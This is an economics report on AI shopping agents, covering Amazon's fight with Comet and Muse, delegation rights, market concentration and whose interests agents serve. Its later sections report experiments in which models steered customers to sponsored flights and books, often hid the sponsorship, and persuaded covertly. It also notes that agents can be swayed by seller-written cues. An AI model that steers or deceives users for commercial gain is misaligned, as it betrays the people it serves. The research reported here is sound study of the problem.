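Amazon wants to protect its advertising, but it also wants agents to identify themselves, and it says neither Comet nor Muse did. Retailers have good reason to want this, because a program using a customer's account at unusual speed may be her assistant or may belong to someone who stole her password. If helpful agents are disguised as human users, the retailer's fraud checks become less reliable for everyone.

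Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage that the agent can use without reading the contents. Both claims could be true, since Amazon objects to the details being stored and Meta's statement is about who can see them. An outside security audit would be more useful than either company's statements.

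Even if the passwords are safe, an agent inside an account can spend the customer's money. When Amazon asked for a rehearing, it said the ruling exposed website owners and the public to "rogue actions and unintended consequences", according to MLex (2026). But the Microsoft marketplace experiment showed that some models are much easier to trick than others, which is a better reason to test agents than to exclude them all.

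The appeals court found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and its evidence of harm to customers weak and abstract. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. Agents tend to take the first offer they receive, which supports that concern better than Amazon's evidence did. But people often choose from the top of the page too, and Amazon sells some of those places to advertisers. A customer whose agent shops badly bears most of the harm herself and can stop using it, but she can do little about fraud caused by other people's agents.

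Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and so show people products without taking their shopping history into account. That could be a loss for someone who always needs the same size of shoe. Other customers may have chosen an agent because they would rather not have Amazon decide what they see.

Finally, Amazon says that an app that buys from other businesses should respect their decision on whether to take part, and compares Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app comes between the restaurant and its customer, and often has its own account with both. Muse uses the customer's existing Amazon account to do things she can already do by hand. If Amazon's principle is right, it should also apply when Amazon's own agent buys from other brands through Buy For Me.

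### A right to send an agent

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask whether the platform, the user, or a certification scheme should decide if an account holder may use an agent. They define a delegation right as a user's authority to let an agent do what she may already do in her account. She could withdraw that authority at any time, and it would not give the agent's provider any independent claim to access the platform.

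Their model is about how much each party is willing to invest. An agent provider has to adapt its product to a particular store, and users spend time setting up their preferences. After that, a platform that can shut the agent out is in a strong position to demand a share of the benefits, which economists call hold-up. A provider that expects this may not build the agent at all. The parties could try to agree on terms beforehand, but software and security threats change too quickly for a contract to cover everything.

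Letting users send any agent they like reduces hold-up. But the agent's provider will spend too little on stopping it from leaking data, overloading websites or helping fraudsters, because some of the harm falls on others.

An example with invented numbers shows both problems. Suppose adapting an agent to Amazon costs $6 million, and the agent then produces $10 million of benefits for its provider and users. It also causes $5 million of fraud losses, of which $1 million falls on the provider and users and $4 million on Amazon and other people. Security checks costing $2 million would prevent all the fraud.

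If Amazon can refuse the agent, it can wait until the provider has paid to adapt it and then ask for half of the $10 million. That would leave the provider and users with $5 million, less than the cost of adapting the agent, so nobody builds it. If Amazon has to admit every agent, the provider builds one but skips the checks, because they cost $2 million and save its own side only $1 million. Under certification, Amazon has to admit the agent only if it passes the checks, and building it is still worthwhile.

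| Who decides | What the provider does | Gain to the provider and users | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Builds nothing | $0 | $0 |
| The user | Builds the agent without checks | $3 million | –$1 million |
| The user, if the agent is certified | Builds the agent with checks | $2 million | $2 million |

With different numbers, a different rule would be best. If the agent caused only $1 million of fraud in total, the checks would cost more than they saved, and free access would be best. If no checks could prevent the $5 million of fraud, letting Amazon refuse access would be better. Zhang and Xu likewise conclude that the best rule depends on the setting. User control looks better where most of the value comes from capable agents and users' effort, and platform control where privacy or the security of the whole system matters most. Their simulations illustrate this reasoning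 and do not estimate what would happen at Amazon.

Agents that skip adverts could also reduce Amazon's incentive to invest in its platform. Amazon spends money on payment security, fraud detection and the store itself, all of which make agents more useful. Suppose an improvement costs $3 million and would bring in $4 million, half of it from advertising. If agents skip the adverts, it brings in only $2 million, and Amazon has no reason to make it. Amazon could respond by charging agents for access or raising its commissions, but then shoppers and sellers would pay for what advertisers used to fund.

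The proposed right excludes agents that bypass security systems or override access controls, even if a customer has authorised them. The version of Comet that Amazon says got around a barrier within a day would therefore probably not qualify. But that barrier existed to keep Comet out, and the right would be worthless if a platform could block all agents and then disqualify any that got past the block. Certification is meant to prevent this by stopping platforms from refusing a certified agent merely because it is automated. The certifier would then have considerable power over both sides. If Amazon wrote the standard, rivals might find it hard to meet, whereas one written by Meta would be easy.

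## Will a few companies control the agents?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). If people had a right to send an agent into any shop, most of the agents they sent would, for now, come from these three companies. How much power this would give the companies depends on how easily their users could leave and how many sales a seller would lose by refusing their terms, neither of which is measured by market share.

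### What the 84% counts

The figure comes from the market-research company Sensor Tower and counts users, not purchases. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* puts ChatGPT at 46.4%, Google's Gemini at 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude at 10.3%. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives their monthly users as 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a month counts as much as someone whose agent does all her shopping. Judging by these numbers, a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini also seems to be counted once for each.

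Other measures give different leaders. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of time spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026. Claude, which many people use on the web, is not among the three. BrightEdge, which sells search-marketing software, credits ChatGPT with 84.7% of the visits that AI assistants sent to websites in May, and OpenAI with 96% of live agent activity on the web. The last figure is closest to what agents do when they shop, but it may understate Google's share because Google can answer many questions from its own search index without visiting a site.

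Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. In May 2026, the three leaders alone brought the total to 3,026, and the 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. But the market was more concentrated in December 2024, when ChatGPT's 65.3% share (Digital Applied, 2026) contributed 4,264 by itself. The May 2026 total would have been at most about 3,270, even if a single company had held the remaining 15.6%.

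Users have also shown that they can leave quickly. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude took the lead in early March 2026, while people were boycotting OpenAI over a $200 million Pentagon contract. According to Huang, people uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate in the worst week. ChatGPT regained its lead in daily downloads within days, but Claude's share of US users rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% over the year to May. By another company's count, Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, grew even faster, from 1.6% to 15.2% of the chatbot app market in a year (Fortune, 2026).

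Many people use more than one AI assistant, so they don't have to leave one to try another. *Beyond Search* (Firullo, 2026) found that about half the participants in a study of online behaviour used AI chatbots, and about 40% of those used more than one. Economists call this multi-homing, and they call using only one single-homing.

All of this evidence is about chatbots, though, and mostly about people asking them questions. Asking a different chatbot the same question takes almost no effort. Replacing an agent that has your passwords, your card and two years of your preferences is harder, so the switching in early 2026 may overstate how freely people will switch agents later.

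### Easy to start, hard to grow

The Autorité de la concurrence distinguishes between entering this market and expanding in it. A new company can launch an agent by renting an AI model instead of training its own. Reaching tens of millions of people is much harder, and most of the forces that favour large companies apply at that stage.

Defaults are the most obvious advantage large companies have. Google can pre-install Gemini on Android phones, which more than seven in ten smartphone owners in France use. Microsoft puts Copilot inside Word and Excel. To use a different agent, a phone owner has to hear about it, install it and let it read her calendar and messages. She has little reason to bother if the default agent is good enough, and using it gives its provider more information to improve it. One company told the authority that the main obstacle for assistants is often access to users,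 not the quality of the model.

Companies without their own phone or operating system can try to make deals to put their agents in other companies' products. Perplexity made a deal to put its agent on Samsung phones, and xAI made one to put Grok in the search bar of the messaging app Telegram. But an outside agent often gets more limited access than the product owner's agent. Several companies told the authority that a built-in agent can reach documents, calendars and messages more directly than a rival, even when the rival is technically allowed to connect.

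Being the default on a phone or in an office suite helps an agent that is good enough, but it has not decided the market so far. OpenAI became the leader without owning either, mainly by being first. Apple has had Siri on its phones since 2011, but that did not make up for Siri's weaknesses, and Apple has now turned to Google's models to improve it.

### Meta and WhatsApp

A company that owns a popular service can also shut rival agents out of it. In January 2026 Meta barred other companies' AI chatbots from WhatsApp's Business API, which businesses use to exchange messages with customers. PPC Land reports that this left Meta AI as the only assistant on the service. WhatsApp has about three billion users, many of whom could talk to an assistant there without installing anything.

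Meta then replaced the ban with fees. In April the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that the fees had the same practical effect as the ban. In June it ordered Meta to restore its rivals' access while its investigation continues. This interim order is not a final ruling that Meta broke the law. The Commission issues such orders when waiting could do serious damage, and its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted".

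Meta has argued that chatbots strain a system designed for businesses to answer customers, and that people can find AI assistants in many other places. The second point is true, as ChatGPT's billion users show, but it is less persuasive for a small newcomer, which needs cheap access to people who have never heard of it. The change from a ban to fees also matters for any future rule on access, because a high enough fee can keep rivals out as effectively as a ban.

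### Data and memory

An agent's provider sees what people ask for, which answers they accept and which they complain about. It can use this to improve the agent, which attracts more users. A provider with a search engine has a further advantage because it already knows how to find and rank the most useful pages. Large providers can also afford to license news and other content. The Autorité de la concurrence cites a deal between Meta and the publisher News Corp worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

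Fresh, broad data is a large advantage for a general assistant, which has to answer questions about anything. It matters less for an agent that handles a company's purchasing, which depends more on the company's own records. The company can give those records to any provider.

Agents also lack the strongest force that concentrated social media in a few companies. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, but an agent doesn't work better just because a friend uses the same one. The authority does point to indirect effects, in which a large user base attracts shops, advertisers and developers whose services make the agent more useful.

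An agent's memory of each user can keep that user from switching to a rival. An agent that remembers a user's shoe size, her allergies and which airline she refuses to fly gives her better results than a new one, and the gap widens the longer she uses it. Suppose a rival would be worth $3 a month more to her once it knew her equally well, but teaching it would take four hours of her time, which she values at $20 an hour. She would need 27 months to recover that $80, so she would probably stay. This is lock-in, where leaving a provider is so hard that users stay even when a rival is better.

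Providers that want to attract other companies' users have reason to reduce that cost. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool that gives the user a prompt to paste into her old assistant. The assistant writes out what it knows about her, and she pastes the answer into Claude. Gemini soon offered something similar in France. If such a tool cut the time needed to switch from four hours to 30 minutes, switching would cost her $10 and pay off in under four months.

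The method depends on the old provider, which could instruct its assistant to refuse. It also copies the memory only once. Someone using two agents side by side would have to keep copying, because neither agent receives what the user later tells the other. Businesses face further obstacles, such as retraining staff, repeating security checks and waiting for long contracts to end.

### Running costs, standards and bundles

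Agents are expensive to run. France's competition authority cites an estimate by the accounting firm EY that one AI answer cost about 4 cents in 2023, while having an agent organise a complex task costs about $1.20 in 2026. At that price, a user who pays $20 a month and delegates 30 such tasks costs her provider $36, a loss of $16. With a million such users, the provider loses $16 million a month. Google can cover losses like that from its advertising business for years, but a start-up needs investors to cover them.

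Serving one more customer costs most software companies almost nothing, so the largest company has by far the lowest average cost. With agents, even the market leader must pay a lot to serve another million users. The advantage therefore goes more to companies with money and their own data centres than to those with the most users. Companies without enough computing power may have to rent it from competitors. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, all of which offer their own agents.

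Control of technical standards could become another source of power. If agents can order only from shops that support their protocol, and small shops can afford to support only one, shops will choose the protocol of the most popular agent. That agent can then buy from more places, which makes it more popular. A company that controls the protocol could also prioritize the features its own agent needs, leaving rivals to catch up.

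Few shops seem to have committed to a protocol so far. PPC Land reports that a scan of more than three million websites in May 2026 found only 26 using Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe have joined the council that steers it, so Google no longer sets its direction alone. OpenAI's competing protocol has an open-source licence, so anyone may copy it, but shops that use the original would not automatically use the copy.

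Bundling adds to the effect of defaults. Suppose a company already pays for office software that includes an AI assistant, and a rival assistant costs $10 a month per employee. The rival has to be worth at least $10 a month more per employee than the assistant the company already has. The owner of the office software may charge nothing extra for its assistant until rivals give up, and then raise the price. The authority lists this kind of pricing among the risks but does not accuse any company of it.

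### How an agent gains power over sellers

Suppose a seller earns $20 on each sale before commission, and 100 of her customers come through one agent. If she refuses the agent's terms, a share *d* of them will still buy from her, either through another agent or by visiting her shop directly. Refusing therefore earns her 100 × *d* × $20. If she accepts a commission of *c* dollars a sale, she earns 100 × ($20 − *c*). Accepting is at least as good as refusing when

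*c* ≤ 20(1 − *d*).

If three quarters of the customers would find her anyway, *d* is 0.75 and she will pay at most $5. If only a tenth would, *d* is 0.1 and she will pay up to $18, which leaves her $2 of her $20.

In this formula, how much an agent can charge depends on whether its users single-home, meaning they shop only through that agent, and not on its market share. An agent with 60% of all shoppers can charge only $5 if most of them also look elsewhere, while one with 10% can charge $18 if its users buy whatever it finds without checking elsewhere.

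Firullo's figure gives a rough idea of what *d* might be today. Suppose 40 of the 100 customers also use another agent and all of them find the seller through it, while 10 of the remaining 60 go to her shop directly. Then *d* is 0.5 and the highest commission she would accept is $10. These assumptions favor the seller, because people with two agents may not ask both about the same purchase.

In 2006, the economist Mark Armstrong analysed markets in which people on one side use a single platform and those on the other side join several. He called this a competitive bottleneck. With AI agents, each shopper uses one agent, and sellers deal with every agent because each is the only route to its own users. Providers therefore compete hard for shoppers but barely compete for sellers.

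Competition between providers can therefore be fierce without helping sellers. If a shopper makes ten purchases a year and sellers pay her provider $18 on each, she is worth $180 a year to the provider. Rivals will offer her free service, or even cash back, to win her over. The providers may end up keeping little of the money, but sellers still pay $18 a sale. Many sellers will raise their prices to cover it, and if they charge the same price everywhere, shoppers who don't use agents will pay more too.

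Commissions have a limit, because a seller left with $2 a sale may not be able to pay her rent. If enough sellers close or leave, the agent has less to offer its users. A provider that thinks ahead will charge less than the formula allows, though perhaps not much less to sellers it can easily replace.

*Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case in which *d* is zero. A seller auctions one item, and an intermediary decides which bids reach her. AI agents are part of the paper's motivation, since platforms that connect agents to data and services could become such intermediaries.

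In a simple version of the problem, one buyer values a painting at between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely, and the seller does not know the value. If she sells directly, her best price is $50. The buyer accepts half the time, so she earns $25 on average. If the buyer can reach her only through an intermediary, which sees her price and then adds a fee, her best price is still $50 and the intermediary's best fee is $25. The buyer accepts the total of $75 only a quarter of the time.

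| | Direct sale | Through the intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the buyer | $50 | $75 |
| Chance of a sale | 50% | 25% |
| Seller's average revenue | $25 | $12.50 |
| Intermediary's average revenue | – | $6.25 |

The seller loses twice as much as the intermediary gains, and some buyers who would have paid $50 get nothing.

A more sophisticated auction would not protect the seller's revenue. In Liu and colleagues' model, the intermediary sells one bidder the right to decide every bid the seller sees, and the winner submits whichever set of bids gets the item at the lowest price. Any auction without random elements therefore works like a fixed price. When bidders who value the item very highly are rare but not too rare, the seller's revenue can fall to an arbitrarily small fraction of what she would earn by selling directly.

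Earnings also depend on who commits first. If the intermediary commits to a fixed fee before the seller sets her price, the two swap positions in the painting example, and the intermediary earns $12.50 while the seller earns $6.25. A large agent provider that publishes the same terms for millions of small shops is likely to commit first.

### What could keep the market open

Renting a model makes it much cheaper to enter the market. Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 AI models from several developers, and Google's offers more than 200. A start-up can build an AI travel agent on one of them and spend its money on the parts travellers notice. Perplexity grew by renting models, and even Amazon has used Anthropic's models for its shopping assistant.

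An agent company that relies on another company's model risks depending on a competitor. The supplier can raise prices, change the model without warning or forbid customers to use its output to develop a rival model. Governments can also interfere. In June 2026 a US order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An agent company can protect itself by using several models and switching when one becomes unavailable or too expensive.

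Open-weight models offer more protection. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt it, and nobody can take it back. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have released some. The Autorité de la concurrence doubts that open-weight models will stay competitive in the long run, and the best of them are some months behind the best closed models. A model that is a few months behind is probably good enough for finding headphones under $150. The lag would matter more in bargaining, where the side with the weaker agent tends to get a worse price.

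Agents that handle the work of changing tax preparers could also help people change other services, and perhaps change agents. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect agents to take over the work of leaving a bank or a payroll company, because transferring records, redirecting payments and checking that nothing was lost all have a clear test of success. An agent could run the old and new systems side by side until the new one worked properly.

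The same abilities make it easier to use several platforms at once, which is known as multi-homing. A host who rents out a flat could have an agent copy the listing to a new website and keep the calendars in sync, so the new site would not have to persuade anyone to leave the old one. A shopper's agent could search several shops and rank the results by her own preferences, which is one reason Amazon blocks outside agents.

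Catalini and colleagues make a purely theoretical argument, parts of which suggest that control will be concentrated. They expect lock-in to last where the provider holds information that the user cannot export, such as a long history of interactions. An agent's memory of its user is this kind of information unless the user can move it to another agent. They also argue that whoever controls the last screen a person sees will control the economic value. If agents weaken Amazon's hold on shoppers, some of that power will probably pass to the companies that run the agents.

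Trust may favour large companies too. A payments company that has settled years of disputes can recognise a new fraud faster than a newcomer, and each case it settles makes the next one easier to judge. An agent provider that handled millions of purchases would build a similar record. Shoppers might then choose the largest agent because it was the safest.

### The case that these forces will not be enough

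The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, expects the companies that already dominate digital markets to dominate agents as well (Colville, 2026, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*). It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026, and that each wants its agent to be the one place where people shop, book holidays, read the news and deal with public services.

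Colville argues that the competitors do not start as equals, even though six large launches within a few months look like healthy competition. By the institute's count, Google can connect its assistant to 29 of its own products, and Microsoft can connect its assistant to 18. These include phones, browsers, email, maps and office software, and many of them steer people towards the company's other services. A newcomer with an equally good agent would have no such products.

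Colville argues that once people depended on one or two agents, the providers could charge merchants excessive commissions, favour partners and advertisers, and use personal data to set each customer's price. They would also influence which news people read and might control access to essential services. A shop can recover a high commission by raising its prices, but a person who loses the agent she uses to deal with her bank and her doctor has no similar way to offset the loss.

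Colville accepts that these risks are lower where users can easily change agents. The disagreement with the optimists is mostly about facts, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own neither a phone system nor an office suite, had 56.7% of users between them in May 2026, which is evidence against the idea that only the old giants can win. But they won most of those users when assistants mainly answered questions. An agent that manages someone's week needs access to their email and calendar, which Google and Microsoft often control. Gemini's growth also supports Colville, since Huang attributes it partly to Android and Google's other services.

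The WhatsApp case supports both sides. Meta tried to use an existing service to keep out competing assistants, as Colville would expect. But within about five months the Commission ordered Meta to let them back in, much faster than it has acted in most earlier cases against technology companies.

### Three ways it could go

The market could develop in at least three directions.

| Scenario | What it would look like | Signs that would favour it |
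|---|---|---|
| A few gatekeepers | Most people use one agent, usually the one on their phone or in their office software | The leaders' shares stop changing; fewer people use several agents; providers block memory exports; outside agents lose access to email and messages |
| Rivals for users, gatekeepers for sellers | Several large providers compete, but each user relies on one of them | Shares keep changing and agents stay cheap or free, while sellers pay rising commissions to all of them |
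| Interchangeable agents | People combine or replace agents as easily as web browsers | Memory moves freely; agents built on rented or open-weight models gain users; sellers can refuse an agent's terms without losing many sales |

The chatbot market currently looks most like the third scenario, because people try several chatbots and the leader has been losing market share. Agents that store memories and payment details seem more likely to lead to the second scenario, which can happen without a monopoly or misconduct if users find one good agent and stop looking. The first scenario would probably also require phone and software companies to disadvantage competing agents, which regulators are already watching for.

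Market shares may keep changing in both the second and third scenarios, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two. A better test is how a seller's sales change when it stops dealing with an agent. Amazon's decision to block Muse will provide some evidence, but most Muse users know Amazon and can go there themselves, so Amazon's *d* is probably close to one. A shop that few people know by name would provide better evidence.

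## Whose interests does an AI agent serve?

An agent provider that can charge one seller $18 a sale and another only $5 has a reason to prefer that its users buy from the first. Suppose a shopper asks her agent for noise-cancelling headphones under $150 and ends up with a mediocre pair. The agent may have misread what she wanted, its provider may earn more when she buys that pair, or the manufacturer may have written a product description that misled the agent. She sees a sensible-sounding recommendation in each case, but the remedies differ. A better model may misread her less often and still favour products that earn its provider more.

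### Misreading the buyer

An agent has to guess whatever its user has not told it. Hadfield and Koh note that, if prices are held fixed, a wrong guess has the same effect as a mistake by the buyer.

An AI agent has a harder time guessing what a person wants when many characteristics matter. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Liang in which AI "clones" look for matches on people's behalf. The clones can search an unlimited number of candidates, but each is a slightly inaccurate copy of its owner. If enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on their clones. This is more of a concern for choosing a business partner or a flatmate than for choosing headphones.

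Misreading can also distort prices. In a large market, random and independent mistakes mostly cancel out. But if millions of people use the same model, their agents may all make the same mistake. If they all favor whichever product is listed first, its price could rise even though nobody likes it better, and prices would become a worse guide to what people want.

Shared mistakes don't always hurt buyers, though. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Dai and Koh (2024) in which distorted choices can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. For example, an agent that gives too much weight to price will sometimes buy a worse product, but it also pressures sellers to charge less.

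### How providers earn money

The main consumer agents have a free version and several paid subscriptions, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. Software developers who build on the underlying models usually pay by the amount of text the models process. This income doesn't depend on which product a shopper buys, but income from commissions and advertising can. Providers have a strong reason to want both, because a subscription may not cover the cost of running a heavily used agent.

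OpenAI began adding adverts to ChatGPT in early 2026. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. Anthropic said soon afterwards that Claude would stay free of adverts. These policies can change. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that the industry had earlier described advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

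Keeping adverts separate from answers matters because an advert shown beside a recommendation does not change the recommendation. The Autorité de la concurrence is concerned that advertising and partnerships could influence the answers. It also warns of self-preferencing, where a company steers users towards its own products.

### A small weight on the commission

Suppose product A gives the buyer $40 of benefit, after subtracting its price, and pays the provider $2. Product B gives her $37 and pays the provider $10. An agent that considers only the buyer picks A. Now suppose the agent adds *w* times the provider's payment to the buyer's benefit. It picks B when

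37 + 10*w* > 40 + 2*w*, which means *w* > 0.375.

The agent therefore picks B if it values a dollar for the provider more than 37.5 cents for the buyer. Each time it picks B, the buyer loses $3 and the provider gains $8. She is unlikely to notice, because B is a decent product and she never finds out what A would have been like.

If B gave her only $25 of benefit, *w* would have to exceed 1.875 for the agent to pick it. A small weight is hard to detect because it changes close decisions but not obvious ones. Even if nobody writes *w* into the software, a company that tests several versions of its agent and keeps whichever earns the most could end up with one that behaves as if *w* were positive.

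### Asking a model to favour sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily AI models put a company's income ahead of a customer's interests. They had 23 models act as assistants for a travel company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. In the main test, a model recommended either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

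Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to customers who seemed poor.

In another test, the customer asked for a particular flight that was not sponsored. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and when they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. The researchers found no false statements about either flight.

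Wu and colleagues varied both the commission and the customer's wealth, and found that models responded less consistently to the size of the commission than to the customer's interests. Many seemed to favour sponsors regardless of how much the sponsors paid, so the models were not simply following a formula like the one above. Telling a model to consider only the customer helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

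View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blog post, objects that the models were only following instructions and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. A richer traveller might pay more for a better airline. But airline quality cannot explain the overall result, because the researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial. The point about instructions is a good one, since the experiment shows how easily a provider could steer its customers but is not evidence that any provider does.

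Customers may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier sponsorship experiments with twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) removed the effect in all of them. The remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products. The customer also has to know to ask, and she has little chance to do so if the agent buys without showing her the options.

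### Do buyers notice?

Salvi and colleagues tested steering on people by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

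Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The table's last column gives the average share of their guesses that were right, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
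| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion had a much larger effect than placement. The labels and the warning made little difference, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Persuasion was less effective when hidden, but the rate was still nearly double that of the search page.

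It is less clear that the participants were worse off. When the researchers offered them $1 in place of the book, roughly a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When participants learned which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer in the persuasion groups wanted to keep theirs. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites this experiment to warn that a buyer's choice of a sponsored product does not measure the buyer's loss.

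The sponsored books in the experiment were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the others. Real sponsors are not chosen at random and may do more harm. A seller who pays a $10 commission has to recover the money, perhaps by raising the price or using cheaper materials.

*Selective Elicitation* is about how an agent can steer shoppers less visibly, through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. Suppose the headphones with the longest battery life pay the highest commission. An agent could ask the shopper how long her flights are but not whether she finds heavy headphones uncomfortable. Every later step could then be honest, but the recommendation would still be based on a slanted set of questions.

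### Sellers who write for agents

Sellers may be able to influence even an agent whose provider is honest. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) had AI models shop in an imitation online store. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels to measure how each affected the agents' choices. The table shows how such changes would affect a product that an agent otherwise chose 10% of the time.

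| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| An "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| An average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents slightly penalized products labeled as sponsored. Advertising could still pay, because sponsors usually also buy a better position, which strongly affected what the agents chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner of the page, and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. Telling agents to ignore position did not help much, and the bias persisted when they read a plain text list.

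The effect of the "Overall Pick" label suggests that agents may not free shoppers from marketplaces. The marketplace decides which products get the label and which appear in the top row, so it could steer another company's agent without paying that company.

Sellers control their own product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had one AI model rewrite a product's description to appeal to the buying agents, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few produced large gains, including nearly 22 points for one mousepad with GPT-4.1. A seller can try many versions and keep the best, so the potential gain is probably larger than these single-attempt averages.

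*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures such influence in money. The researchers showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the sentences and reworded facts they tested led the model to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but the price increases needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest, a seller could charge $21.40 more for $100 headphones and still be chosen half the time. Some of these claims are informative if they are true, and a sensible shopper might also pay something extra for a popular product, though she would be less willing to do so if nobody had checked the claim.

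Most of these results come from GPT-4o, and the models that Allouah and colleagues used for the figures above date from 2025. In a later version of their study, agents were better at simple tasks with one clearly best product but still had strong position biases, which differed between providers and model versions. Cherep (2026) also found, in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, that the way options are presented influences leading models. However, the size of any particular bias may change. Allouah and colleagues found that a model update could drastically change market shares, so a seller could suddenly lose many of its customers without changing its product or price.

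### What two agents read

An agent that searches the web also depends on what other people have written there. In May 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 shopping questions about electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels. It then asked 200 follow-up questions about prices at French retailers, and recorded which websites the agents used.

ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 306 of the 350 opening questions but cited it for only two. It consulted Reddit for 171 of the 200 follow-up questions and never cited it. It was much more likely to cite shops. In the follow-up questions, for example, it consulted the electronics retailer Darty 68 times and cited it 52 times. A shopper who checked ChatGPT's citations would therefore rarely learn that it had looked at Reddit. This doesn't prove that Reddit influenced the answers, but sellers have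 an obvious reason to plant favourable comments there.

Gemini relied on different websites. For follow-up questions, it consulted the price comparison site Idealo 174 times out of 200, so Idealo still acted partly as an intermediary even if the shopper never visited it. For opening questions, Gemini's most common source was YouTube, which Google also owns. This is only weak evidence of self-preferencing, because YouTube came up 68 times and Cdiscount, an unrelated French retailer, came up 66 times.

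The authority warns that its results have no statistical significance and may not match what people see in the apps, but they illustrate how the choice of agent can affect the answer. For example, ChatGPT often turned a French question into an English search, which gave it more English-language sources. A French retailer could lose sales because of this kind of bias, even if no one paid for it.

### When accurate advice makes a buyer worse off

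*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows that an agent can leave some buyers worse off even if it knows exactly what they want, ignores commissions and cannot be fooled. This can happen when the agent recommends products and leaves the choice to the buyer.

The model has three products, of which A is the best, B is in the middle and C is the worst. A shop sells two of them, and buyers without AI consider only those two. When people compare two products, they give too much weight to price or quality, whichever differs more proportionally. An AI assistant can find all three and shows each buyer the two that are best for her at current prices. Sellers know this and change their prices in response.

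The following numbers are invented but follow the model's rules for how people choose. The shop sells A and C. Price differs more than quality in both pairs the buyer sees, so she counts differences in quality at half their true value.

| Product | Value to the buyer | Price without AI | Price with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $45 | $40 |
| B | $60 | Not in the shop | $15 |
| C | $20 | $6 | $4 |

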